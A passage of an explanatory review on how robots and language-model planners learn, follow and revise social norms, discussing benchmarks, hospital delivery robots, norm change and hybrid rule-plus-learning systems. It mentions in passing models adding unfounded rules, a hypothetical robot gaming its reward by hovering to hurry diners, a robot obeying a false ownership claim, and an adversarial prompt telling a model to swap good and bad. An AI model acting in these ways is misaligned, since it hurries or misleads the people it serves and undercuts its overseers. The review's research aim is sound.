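GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models, chose the expected object in 57% of cases when it had only the description. Adding a version of the scene in formal logic raised this to 60%, and also listing the norms raised it to 99.6%. The average across all the models rose from about 45% with only the description to 71% with all three inputs. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models lack strong knowledge of such norms but can follow them when somebody states them.

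The results for people make this conclusion less certain. Even in the 51 selected scenes, only 31% to 65% of people's answers named the expected object and nothing else, depending on the norm. Many people also ticked another object, and some did not choose the expected one. A model that picked something else may have understood the scene as well as these people did. The researchers had also built the cases from the norms on the list, so the models could tell from it which of several reasonable interpretations the researchers had in mind.

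A robot in a real kitchen could ask which mug the person wants. The test excluded such questions to measure what models infer by themselves. It also used models from 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

Models do much better when asked directly about a norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories and 30 four-panel comic strips about five norms, including knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a line. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each story, the models had to name the norm, say whom it applied to, and answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had broken the norm and whether anyone had scolded the person who did.

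On average they answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.6% for the comic strips. They had the most trouble with stories in which a bystander scolds others for not objecting to a violation. These stories involve metanorms, which are norms about how people should respond to violations. Metanorms matter for a robot that has to decide whether to speak up when a visitor jumps a queue.

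GPT-4o did best, although it had also written the stories and drawn the comics. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for bias by having a different program redraw the littering comics, and GPT-4o still came first. The test is quite easy because most of the questions have only two possible answers and the stories are about familiar norms.

These models recognised norms in pictures most of the time, while the newer planners in NormAct usually failed to follow them. The two tests differ in too many ways to measure the gap exactly, but one obvious difference is that Chowdhury and colleagues asked the models about the norm, which indicated that there was one to look for. In NormAct, a general reminder raised compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%. Designers could, and probably should, include such a reminder in every instruction, though the planners would still break more than half of the norms.

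### Right by luck

Even if a robot learned every norm in its training text and always acted on them, one could still object that it behaves well only because it learned from the right people. Olson (2022) makes this argument in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. If a system's beliefs about right and wrong depend entirely on its data, they will be only as good as that data. Olson calls this epistemic luck, a philosophical term for reaching a true belief by chance.

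Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people it talked to. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and had also said that it loved feminism. Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Engineers can filter out such material, but Olson expects there will always be more of it.

The objection applies to moral norms but not to pure conventions. Nobody can work out from first principles that people wear suits to business meetings, so a robot has to learn this from others, as people do. But the rule against hitting someone with a bat follows from a more basic principle about harming people. Olson wants machines to have such principles from the start and to check what they learn against them. A machine could then record that a community approves of something without treating it as right.

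Olson proposes a test based on research with children, in which psychologists ask whether an action would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. An engineer would first train a system on ordinary judgements, then on the same judgements reversed, along with odd exceptions such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. The system should change its judgements about wearing suits but not about hitting people with bats. If it changes both, its earlier answers were right only by luck.

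Olson partly anticipates a good reply, which is that someone has to choose the built-in principles, so the robot would depend on the luck of having good engineers instead of good data. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but takes the problem seriously. People also get their first principles from elsewhere, usually their upbringing, and we don't normally conclude that they are good only by luck.

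A language model's training text contains arguments against cruelty and criticism of bad customs as well as verdicts, so a model might learn from it the reasons that Olson wants to build in. A test like Olson's could help show whether the model would hold on to those reasons under pressure. Olson could reply that even a model with good values may lose them if someone retrains it on enough bad examples, which is much easier to do to a machine than to a person.

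The objection matters little for most of what a delivery or grocery robot does, because where to queue and when to greet people are largely conventions. It matters more when a community's habits are harmful. A robot that learned from a ward where staff routinely ignored patients' refusals would learn to ignore them too. Some cases involve both kinds of norm. Where a robot should wait at a junction is mostly a matter of convention, but trapping a wheelchair user in the road is wrong whatever the local convention.

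Eriksson and colleagues suggest that models were better at predicting how societies differ over kissing and flirting because people write more explicitly about behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, a robot will learn least about the norms that people find too uninteresting to discuss, which probably include many of the norms of corridors and pavements.

### How much of the case against data survives

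These results weaken the claim that social norms are too numerous and context-dependent for a machine to learn from data. Few people can have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, one of the 555 American scenes, yet models estimated the ratings across the whole set better than almost anyone. They must have generalised from other cases. The results also weaken the complaint that data contain only behaviour. Text includes people's judgements and many of their reasons, so models that learn from it can often tell a widespread habit from something people object to.

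Arnold and Scheutz's doubts about using that knowledge are better supported. They argued that a competent agent has to recognise which norm matters as a situation develops, and the planners in NormAct usually failed to do this without help. Stating the norm more than doubled compliance, which also gives some support to their preference for explicit norms. But describing the facts worked almost as well for Gemini, which suggests that a robot may not always need the norm stated if it can learn what to look for.

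Their point about local relationships also holds. Models predict an American average well, but they are poor at predicting how other societies differ from it. They had similar trouble with NormGym's hidden norms in a single café. A robot cannot infer from a rating for "reading in church" what a particular congregation expects on a particular morning, and a model's training data cannot include expectations that arose after training ended.

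Most of these experiments test whether a model can find and follow a familiar norm where it plainly applies, which leaves largely untested whether the model understands the norm's spirit. The mug study comes closest to testing whether a model can tell when one norm should give way to another, but the same two priority rules settle all 2,000 of its conflict cases. None of the experiments includes a case like the electrician in the library.

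## When relationships, facts and needs change

A robot that follows a norm correctly in the morning can get it wrong in the afternoon because something has changed. According to Arnold and Scheutz, the spirit of a norm lets people adjust when relationships, facts or needs change. The community can also change the norm itself. Each kind of change requires the robot to revise a different item in its memory.

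| What changes | Example | Is the norm different? | What the robot has to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relationship | A patient withdraws consent | No | Its record of consent, or of someone's role |
| A fact | Someone spills oil in an aisle | No | Its belief about the aisle |
| A need | People in distress fill a quiet corridor | Usually not, but another norm may take priority | Its priorities in that place while the need lasts |
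| The community's norm | People stop shaking hands | Yes | The norm, including its prevalence and the strength of the demand |

When circumstances change, a robot can easily revise the wrong rule or belief. Suppose a manager tells a cleaning robot that aisle 4 is unsafe because the floor is wet. If the robot adds a rule against cleaning aisle 4, it will still skip the aisle next week. If it changes only its belief about the floor, it will go back once the floor is dry. A robot makes the opposite mistake if it treats every declined handshake as one visitor's preference and keeps offering a hand long after the custom has died out.

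### Consent and roles

Suppose a patient lets a robot help her dress at 9.00 and tells it to stop at 9.10. The norm of helping only with consent stays the same, but the robot has to update its record of her consent. It should keep the earlier entry and add a new one, with the time of each. Otherwise, anyone who later checked whether the robot was allowed to touch her at 9.05 would wrongly conclude that it was not.

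A robot should probably need less evidence to accept a refusal than to accept consent. If it mistakenly hears a refusal, the patient usually waits a little longer for help, but if it mistakenly hears a yes, it may touch someone who said no. Stopping at once isn't always safe, though, because a robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed has to put them down first.

A change of role can affect many norms at once. Suppose a woman visiting her brother in hospital faints and becomes a patient herself. Before she fainted, a hospital robot could mention to other visitors that she was there, and it could expect her to step aside for beds. Now it must keep her presence confidential, and it can no longer expect her to step aside. If its norms refer to roles, the robot can change her role from visitor to patient and the right norms will apply. A robot that had learned how to treat her from past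 encounters would have to unlearn each habit separately. She is also still her brother's visitor, so the robot must be able to store two roles for one person.

Relationships also limit the norm of giving directions. Arnold and Scheutz note that people may refuse to tell a stranger the way to their home, and that someone who begins with "Hey jerk" is not owed an answer. The first limit protects privacy, and a robot should observe it on behalf of the people it works for. The second probably matters less for a robot, which has little reason to take offence.

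### Facts that expire

A change in the facts is often temporary. When a fire alarm sounds, shoppers leave the queue, and when it stops, the queueing norm applies again. But it may be unclear who is next, because some people will expect their old places back while others will start a new queue. A robot that has the right norm and knows the alarm is over would still have to find out which order people accept.

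The robot also has to record the fact at the right scale. During the San Francisco blackout, each driverless taxi responded to a dark traffic light at its own junction, but the important fact was that the power was out across the district. In Pittsburgh, the important fact was that a woman in the road could get out of it only by the kerb ramp.

### Paramedics in the library

Designers usually assume that the context determines the norms, so a robot recognises a library and then applies its norms. Arnold and Scheutz argue that norms can also determine what counts as the context. When the paramedics in their example carry the patient from the library through the office and the bookshop, the emergency makes the three places a single context for a few minutes, and everyone in it should make way.

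A robot that chose its norms by location would behave wrongly when paramedics took a stretcher from a library into a bookshop. It would switch from the library's norms to the bookshop's and might treat the paramedics as customers. It needs to keep following the norms for a medical emergency wherever the stretcher goes.

This context doesn't include everything near the patient. The electrician making the critical repair may be closer to the patient than the bookseller is, but is outside this context because the repair also protects people from harm.

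In another of their examples, two adults telling each other crude jokes would be expected to stop when they entered a primary school, but perhaps not if they were doing maintenance there in summer. The norm is meant to protect children from such language, so the building matters only because children are usually in it.

A sceptic could accept both examples and still hold that contexts determine norms. Malle and colleagues already count events and the people present as part of the context, so the paramedics' arrival creates a new one. Arnold and Scheutz also allow that the three places could be described as one broader context. An engineer could define this context as "within sight of a medical emergency" and add a priority for urgent safety work.

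The examples show that a robot can't rely on a fixed map from places to norms, but not that norms of this kind are impossible to formalise. The robot may need to know the reason for a norm to work out where the context ends, and it may need to know the context to work out which norms apply. It could start with a best guess about both and use each to correct the other.

### One robot, two wards

Needs can differ between places even when the robot and its task are the same. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) report an ethnographic study of how hospital staff worked with the delivery robot TUG. They found dramatic differences between the medical units and the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth. They traced these to differences between the patients, whose needs affected the staff's goals, how they organised their work, how they dealt with each other, and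 how they used the space.

In the medical units, staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot cost them more effort than it saved. Heavy traffic and clutter in its path also caused it to break down. It disrupted their work, and they resisted using it. The post-partum units made it part of their routine, and one worker there called it "my buddy", according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*

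Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, reports that TUG kept to fixed hours and needed somebody to load it with linen. Oncology staff often had to stop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, so there might be nobody to load it. On the post-natal ward, a maintenance worker was always available.

This complicates the use of TUG as an example of a robot with bad manners. Some of the resentment was about interruptions, which better social behaviour might have reduced, but some was about the extra work. Even a perfectly polite robot would still have annoyed people who had no time to load it. The study also took place in one hospital, in units that differed in several ways at once, so it can't show how much each difference contributed.

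An engineer could handle stable differences between wards by giving each ward its own settings, such as whether the robot announces its arrival aloud. Those settings would not be enough where needs change by the hour, for example when a mother on a calm ward starts to bleed heavily. The robot would then have to detect the emergency or be told about it, and put staying out of the way ahead of delivering on time.

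Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which makes errors more likely. At that rate, a nurse would be interrupted 80 times in an eight-hour shift, and a robot that asked for attention ten times would add about 12%.

Some newer robots serve many more wards. ChristianaCare's *charting nurse led innovation* describes a three-year pilot, launched in 2022, in which an American health system used three robots across more than 80 inpatient units to take routine work off nurses. With about 27 units for each robot, one set of social rules is unlikely to suit every unit.

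Evidence on whether hospitals keep such robots is hard to interpret. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that journalists contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi, a robot that assists nurses. Five confirmed that they were still using it, and the others did not reply. Those others may still use it too, and a hospital might drop a robot for many reasons besides its social behaviour. In January 2026 the pavement-robot company Serve Robotics bought Moxi's maker, so one company now has to deal with the norms of both pavements and hospital wards.

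### Twenty years of everyday norms

The faster norms themselves change, the more often a designer has to revise them. Some evidence comes from the survey of 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues used to test language models, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, participants rated each of 15 behaviours in 10 situations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

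An earlier study had asked about 12 of these behaviours in the same situations between 2000 and 2003. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings in the 22 societies that form their main analysis. This table shows the largest changes, averaged over all ten situations, along with swearing:

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
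| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Swearing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Ratings for kissing, talking, singing and bargaining hardly changed. The average change across the 12 behaviours is only about +0.06, so "more permissive" in the title refers to a very small overall shift. The researchers conclude that everyday norms changed little in twenty years, although the changes were consistent across societies.

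They also found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. So a robot that mistook a funeral for a party would usually do much worse than one whose norms were twenty years out of date.

The researchers expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour as values became more individualistic, but people became slightly stricter about it. One possible reason is that people now see vulgarity as offensive to those who have to witness it. A designer who had updated a robot by extrapolating from broad trends in values would have wrongly made it more tolerant of vulgarity.

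The comparison has only two dates, so it can't show whether a norm changed gradually or all at once, and some norms change very quickly. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert, whose 2023 critique of norm-following robots drew a reply from Arnold and Scheutz, give the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Within weeks, many Europeans accepted that they should not shake hands or stand within two metres of each other. The survey didn't ask about either behaviour. Its two dates also fall on either side of the pandemic, so it would have missed any norm that changed in 2020 and then changed back.

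### Violation or new norm?

Coggins and Steinert argue that the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Twenty years ago, most observers would have thought an office worker in a T-shirt had misunderstood the dress code, but some of these workers turned out to be ahead of a change. A robot may adapt to such a change too slowly and make an unpopular norm seem more secure than it is, or adapt too quickly and abandon a norm that everyone else keeps.

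Suppose that one visitor in 20 normally declines a handshake, and that a receptionist robot drops the norm if enough of a group of 20 visitors decline. The table shows how likely it is to do so under two thresholds:

| Share of visitors who decline | Robot drops the norm after 3 refusals | Robot drops it after 6 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 8% | 0.03% |
| 15% (a gradual change has begun) | 60% | 7% |
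| 50% (a sudden change) | Over 99% | 98% |

Both thresholds detect a sudden change. The lower one gives a false alarm in about one group in 13, and the higher one usually misses a change in its early stages. Larger groups would reduce both errors, but the robot would take longer to react. Designers also have to decide which mistake is worse. If a disease is spreading, offering a hand too often is probably worse than offering it too rarely.

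### Learning what counts as close

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control system for social robots that can adjust its norms to a new society. The system's designers write the rules, and the robot learns what some of the words in them mean. In the paper's simulation, for example, one rule requires people to keep a "high" distance when a situation is mainly about duty, and another a "medium" distance when it is mainly sociable.

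The words are fuzzy, meaning a measurement can fit each of them to some degree. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. The robot measures how far apart people stand, how loudly they talk and how much they move, and sorts these measurements by type of situation. Once it has enough measurements for one type, it moves the centre of the relevant word's range towards the observed average and adjusts the range's width to match how much people vary.

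The researchers tested this in two simulated societies, A and B. Both had the same 24 rules, covering three behaviours in eight types of situation, but words in the rules such as "medium" and "high" had different meanings in each. A medium distance averaged 0.92 metres in A and 1 metre in B, while a high distance averaged 2.5 metres in A and 3 metres in B. The robot observed 1,000 interactions in each of five runs per society.

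In one version, the robot needed ten observations of the same type of situation before it adapted. The eight types came up in rotation, so the tenth observation about duty came at interaction 73 (9 × 8 + 1). In another version, the robot needed 40 observations of the same type, which it first reached at interaction 313 (39 × 8 + 1). In the first version, the error in the centres of the words was 7.2 over the whole run but 0.3 over the last 200 interactions. The final error was about the same when the robot misidentified a fifth of the situations.

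The robot learned quickly partly because every type of situation was equally common. If only one interaction in 1,000 were an emergency, it would need about 10,000 interactions to observe ten emergencies. The norms also stayed the same throughout each run, so the test shows that the robot can learn a society's habits but doesn't show whether it can keep up when they change. It might, because it adapts to recent observations.

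SONAR learns from what people do, so it can't distinguish people who stand a metre apart because others demand it from people who do so because of the room's size. It also adjusts the meaning of its existing rules but doesn't add new ones. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad accept that nobody could write rules by hand for every situation, and want future versions to learn the rules.

They also tried the system on a small humanoid robot, Nao, which talked with 25 people. It completed 77% of its tasks, such as greeting people and saying goodbye. The participants rated its behaviour as more appropriate than that of the same robot running only a chatbot. The experiment tested the written norms, not the ability to adapt them.

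### Seven troubles with following norms

A robot that kept up perfectly with its community could still behave badly, because many norms are bad. Coggins and Steinert list seven troubles with robots that follow norms:

| Trouble | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Norm biases | A receptionist robot asks all visitors to uncover their faces, which is disrespectful to some Muslim women |
| Paternalism | A robot ignores commands that contain swear words, because its designers think people shouldn't swear |
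| Tyranny of the majority | A robot follows the norm that 51% of its users chose and the other 49% reject |
| Pluralistic ignorance | A robot follows a norm that most people privately dislike but think everyone else supports |
| Paths of least resistance | Staff who believe in equality still choose a male voice for the robot that gives orders |
| Outdated norms | A robot keeps offering to shake hands after people have stopped |
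| Norm change caused by robots | People who bark commands at voice assistants start to talk to each other the same way |

Pluralistic ignorance is especially hard for a robot to detect. Coggins and Steinert cite a study in which many students disliked heavy drinking, but each thought that most others approved of it. A robot that watched them or asked what was normal would record the norm they appeared to support. If the robot then followed that norm, it would give each student another reason to think they were alone in disliking it.

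The 51% case is easier than it looks because, by Malle and colleagues' definition, an evenly divided community may not have a norm. A robot could record the disagreement and ask people what they want.

A norm that a large majority supports is a bigger problem. Coggins and Steinert give the example of racial segregation in the United States, which most white Americans supported for much of the country's history. Segregation was both prevalent and strongly demanded, so it was clearly a norm, and a robot that had learned norms accurately would have helped to enforce it. Better data would not have prevented this, but a principle that didn't come from the majority might have. Olson wants to build such a principle into machines.

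Arnold and Scheutz reply that people also rely on norms when they change things, and sometimes have to. For example, hospital staff who want to abolish a bad custom on their ward need to take turns speaking, listen to objections and keep to what they agree. A robot without norms could talk over a nurse who objects. Arnold and Scheutz add that robots that interact with people can hardly ignore norms altogether.

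This is a good reason to give robots norms about how people challenge and revise other norms, but it doesn't settle whose objections should count. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that the critique deserves a fuller response. The disagreement is also narrower than it may seem, because Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on such robots. They recommend that designers update the norms over time, involve marginalised groups, and discuss with people whether they support a norm or only think others expect it of them.

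### Edit, instruct or retrain

Once somebody has decided that a robot should behave differently, they can edit its rules, instruct it in words or retrain it.

| Method | Speed | Main side effect | Who can order the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule | Hours to months, since somebody has to write and check it | The new rule may conflict with others, though software can look for conflicts | Whoever maintains the rules |
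| Instruct the robot in words | Seconds | The robot may apply the instruction too widely or for too long | Anyone the robot obeys |
| Retrain it | Depends on how quickly new examples arrive | Behaviour that nobody meant to change may change too | Whoever chooses the examples |

Suppose the staff of an oncology ward want a robot to stop announcing itself aloud at night. An engineer could add that rule and check it against the existing ones. The check might reveal a conflict with the rule that the robot must announce itself when it enters a patient's room. Someone would have to decide which rule takes priority, but they would know about the conflict before the robot frightened anyone.

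A nurse could tell the robot to be quiet, which is much faster, but the robot has to work out whether the nurse means now or every night, and whether it may still warn someone who is about to walk into it. Stating a norm also doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow it, as the results for the NormAct planners showed.

Retraining would require examples from many nights and could make the robot quiet on other wards where nobody had complained. Even SONAR's limited form of learning can also change behaviour in other situations. In its simulated societies, the rules for three of the eight types of situation use the term "medium distance". If the robot revises the term's meaning after watching people socialise, it will also stand at a different distance when they are working on an intellectual problem.

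Retraining is still the better method for skills that are hard to put into words, such as how to curve around a slow walker. Arnold and Scheutz accept that if a robot can revise something only through training, there may be little point in discussing it with the robot. But where people can say what is allowed, Arnold and Scheutz want the robot to store the norm in a form that people can change with words. They also note that new data may not mean a new norm. A shop that puts a till outside has only added another place where the old norm of paying applies.

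The methods also differ in how easily people can find out who ordered a change. An edit can be logged with a name and a date. A spoken instruction can come from anyone, and the robot that learned who owned which objects obeyed a user who falsely claimed to be an object's only owner. If a robot retrains itself on what passers-by do, each of them influences it only a little and nobody is responsible for the result, so a minority that objects has nobody to complain to.

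Who should order a change depends on what has changed. A patient can withdraw her own consent, and the robot should not wait for a nurse to confirm it. A shop manager can close an aisle, and a ward's staff can decide how much noise they will tolerate at night, but neither should be able to switch off the infection rules. Nobody can order a change in a community's norm. A company can stop its robots from shaking hands, but visitors may still expect a handshake and think the robots rude.

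A robot can't always tell from a correction which kind of change has happened. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether an objection to an action should lead a robot to reclassify the earlier times it did or saw the same thing. Suppose a patient has let the robot straighten her blanket twenty times and then tells it to stop. She may have withdrawn her consent, in which case the earlier times were fine. Or she may have disliked it all along and been too ill to say so, in which case the robot owes her an apology and should check with other patients who have never objected.

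## Combining written norms with learning

Suppose a patient complains that she never liked having her blanket straightened. A robot can act on this only if it has a norm about touching patients that it can make stricter. A learned tendency to straighten blankets is not enough.

In 2019 Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid approach, which they thought would be the safest and most effective for the foreseeable future. Designers first give the robot legal, moral and social norms that suit its role and community. The robot then adds new norms and updates old ones by taking instructions, watching what people do and how they react, and asking for advice.

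Written norms can cover prohibitions that a robot would rarely see anyone enforce, and learning can pick up local customs that the designers didn't know about.

However, a mistake in the starting norms can be hard to unlearn. Suppose designers tell a canteen robot never to clear a tray until everyone at the table has finished, but the customers would rather have the space. The robot always waits, so it never sees how people would react if it cleared a tray early. It will discover the mistake only if somebody complains or it asks.

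### Collecting the first norms

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to assemble a starting set of norms and improve it. Researchers first choose a community and a role for the robot. To collect the relevant norms, they show people pictures of places and ask which norms apply there, as in the 2021 study of beaches and boardrooms.

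For a robot nursing assistant, they would also read hospital manuals and training materials and interview the people involved. Each entry in the resulting "starting norm base" links a context to an action and gives the norm a strength from −1 (strongest prohibition) to +1 (strongest prescription).

The next stage is a game. A player from the community gives the robot's software a task in words, such as taking medication from the front desk to a patient's room. The software proposes a series of actions, and the player corrects any of three mistakes:

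- The software has the wrong context. The player tells it that it isn't in the patient's room.
- A norm is missing. The player adds that the robot needs the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication.
- A norm has the wrong strength. The software plans to go straight in through an open door, and the player explains that announcing itself matters more.

The player says which of these is wrong, so the software doesn't have to guess what a correction means. It can also propose forbidden actions without harming anyone.

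But players can judge only what the plan mentions. A plan to enter the room and hand over the medication doesn't specify how fast the robot comes in or how close to the bed it stops. Malle and colleagues intend to move the game into virtual reality, where players could see such details. As of 2020, they had not yet tested the whole method.

They also suggest treating speed as a norm. People could then specify how much efficiency matters compared with politeness, perhaps by giving "Be efficient" a strength of 0.3. The robot would receive a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for complying. Otherwise it could accumulate endless rewards for not crashing into objects.

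Adding up these drawbacks would raise the same problem as adding up penalties, because enough small delays could justify a serious offence. As one safeguard, Malle and colleagues suggest a threshold of strength that determines when the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm off against another.

### Clearing a table in four steps

Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot should learn most of this itself. They divide the task into four learning problems, which the robot could work on together:

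1. Learn which situations belong to which context.
2. Learn which norms apply in each context, and represent them in a language with exact meaning.
3. Learn which consistent subset of those norms to follow.
4. Learn which actions best achieve the robot's goals within that subset.

In 2023 they wrote that researchers knew how to solve the fourth problem but that the first three were open.

Consider a robot that clears tables in a restaurant. Four friends are having dinner. Three have finished, and the fourth, Lena, is still eating.

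The robot first has to recognise that a diner has finished, meaning that they don't intend to eat any more. An empty plate is a good sign, but its owner may be about to mop up the sauce. The owner of a half-full plate may have had enough or may have gone to the toilet. The robot therefore has to infer the diner's intention or ask.

Models that process images and text have made this step easier. In NormAct, for example, hints from a small vision model helped a planner, though the planner still often broke the norm.

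The next step is to learn the norms. The strengths below are invented for illustration:

| Norm | Strength |
|---|---|
| Clear the plates of diners who have finished | +0.5 |
| Do not clear plates while someone at the table is still eating | −0.6 |
| Remove broken glass at once | +0.95 |

The robot could not learn the second norm reliably by watching waiters, because a waiter who leaves the plates may be busy. Language models can now suggest norms like these in seconds. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules from pictures of homes and offices. It is still hard to tell which suggestions are real norms. In NormGym, for example, models added unfounded rules.

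The robot then has to choose which norms to follow. Three diners have finished and Lena is still eating, so the first two norms conflict. The second is stronger, so the robot waits. Then a glass breaks over one of the finished plates, and the robot can't remove the glass without taking the plate.

The robot could follow either the second norm alone, with a strength of 0.6, or the other two, with a combined strength of 1.45, so it drops the second norm. No remaining norm forbids it to clear the other two finished plates, and the first norm requires it to. Lena ends up eating alone at a bare table, although the glass was a reason to remove only one plate.

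So choosing among whole norms is too crude. The robot should treat the second norm as a separate requirement for each plate and suspend it for only one. If splinters had landed on all three plates, it should take all three. To work out how far the exception extends, the robot has to know that removing the glass is meant to prevent injuries and waiting is meant to avoid hurrying Lena.

Of the three open problems, this one seems to have progressed least in the work discussed here. Software can find conflicts in a set of SLEEC rules, but people still choose how to fix them. Sermanet and colleagues tried to keep conflicting rules out of their generated sets, and list detecting and resolving the remaining conflicts as future work.

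Finally, the robot learns how to do the job well, for example which route to take and how many plates to stack. Reinforcement learning suits this step, but the robot can learn to exploit whatever the earlier steps missed. A robot rewarded for clearing tables might learn that diners put down their forks sooner if it hovers beside them. Lena would then feel hurried even though the robot had broken none of the three norms.

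### Institutions for a learning robot

Three groups of researchers have built systems that combine written norms with learning. They differ in what people write and what the machine learns.

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) group norms into institutions. An institution lists roles, actions and objects, along with the norms that connect them. In a restaurant, one norm might be that the customer pays before the waiter serves the food.

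An institution doesn't mention any particular person or thing, so a separate "grounding" links it to the real world. Children playing football in a meadow can ground the goalposts as two trees and the goalkeeper role as Tom. Robots on a pitch could use the same institution with a different grounding.

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), a simulated robot called Robby uses a shop institution to learn how to buy a battery, without anyone programming its route or movements. The institution has three norms: get the right goods, pay at the till, and get the goods before paying. Software checks each norm as the robot moves about, and the robot earns its main reward once it has fulfilled all three.

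In a shop with 13 items, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of ten training runs. The researchers then gave the robot detailed information only about the things relevant to the institution, which cut its input from 162 numbers to 39, and almost all the runs succeeded. When they changed what "goods" referred to from a battery to a drill, the robot bought the drill without retraining.

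They also grounded the shop norms in a factory yard. There, the "buyer" was a robot called Forky, getting goods meant lifting a box off a conveyor belt, and paying meant leaving the box at a container's hatch. With the policy from the shop, Forky reached the hatch in most episodes. A robot trained from scratch in the yard had achieved nothing significant after four million steps.

This is useful evidence that written norms can speed up learning and carry over to a new place. But Forky kept only the sequence of fetching something and taking it somewhere. Shoppers pay because the goods belong to somebody else. That reason has no counterpart at a container's hatch, and the policy would transfer equally well if the norm had no purpose.

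A formula can also fail to capture the intent of a norm. Tomic and colleagues explain that a buyer should pick up the desired object and no others, but their formula as printed requires only that the robot pick up the desired object at least once. A robot that took the battery and a drill, and then paid at the till, would fulfil all three norms. The researchers could add a prohibition on taking other objects, but only after someone noticed the gap.

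Tomic and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot is limited to following one institution at a time. People in a shop also follow general norms, such as not bumping into each other or making too much noise. Adding those norms would bring back the problem of deciding which norm should take priority when two conflict.

### A supervisor that removes options

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) keeps the norms separate from the learner. A program called the Normative Supervisor translates the norms and the learner's current situation into a defeasible deontic logic, which can handle obligations with exceptions. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply.

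The supervisor can use the result to remove every action that breaks a norm before the learner chooses, or to pick a "lesser evil" if no action complies. It can also use the result to penalise each violation during training, so the learner pursues its original task and compliance as separate objectives.

A robot in a restaurant would probably need both written norms and learning. Suppose it carries a full tray into a narrow aisle. A guest pushes back a chair in front of it, and a waiter with hot soup comes up behind. Going forward would hit the guest, stopping would block the waiter, and putting the tray down would disturb the nearest diners. A supervisor that checks only the current moment can at best choose the least bad option, but training with penalties could teach the robot to stay out of a crowded aisle.

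Penalties alone are open to the objection by Baum and colleagues that a learner will break a norm if the reward is large enough. Removing the forbidden action avoids this because the learner can no longer take it. Neufeld tested the methods on simple computer games and found that they were "effective, albeit flawed", and worked best in combination. The supervisor has clear facts to work with in such games, which it would not have in a restaurant.

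People write the norms in this design, and the learner only learns how to do its task within them. The robot can therefore follow the wording of a norm but miss its spirit, as with any written rule. Suppose the supervisor forbids taking a plate from a diner who is still eating, and the kitchen staff discover nuts in the meal of a diner with an allergy. The robot ought to take the plate, but the supervisor will block it unless somebody has written an exception.

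The theorem prover can also reach a wrong conclusion from wrong facts. If the robot's camera software wrongly reports that Lena has finished, the prover will validly infer that the robot may take her plate. The engineers could at least see which of the two parts had failed.

### Constitutions in plain language

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind write rules in ordinary language instead of logic. They put this list of rules, which they call a "constitution", before a request to a model. The model then judges whether an instruction to a robot violates the rules.

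Models also write most of the rules. The researchers start with real pictures from robots and from people wearing cameras. One model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change. A model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. A process called auto-merge adds a rule to the constitution only if it isn't redundant and doesn't conflict with the others.

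In another process, auto-amending, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats. For instance, the rule that a robot may not injure a human being would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model adds a clause about minimising harm.

The researchers tested 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether instructions are undesirable and compares the answers with people's. They tested each one under normal conditions and with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

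| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A short rule based on what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

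The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the last row. The average without a constitution is 58.6%, but most of the gain comes from the swapped condition. Under normal conditions, the gain is about four percentage points. Even that comparison is uneven because, without a constitution, the researchers asked the model whether the instruction was undesirable, which they consider a more ambiguous question than whether it violated a rule.

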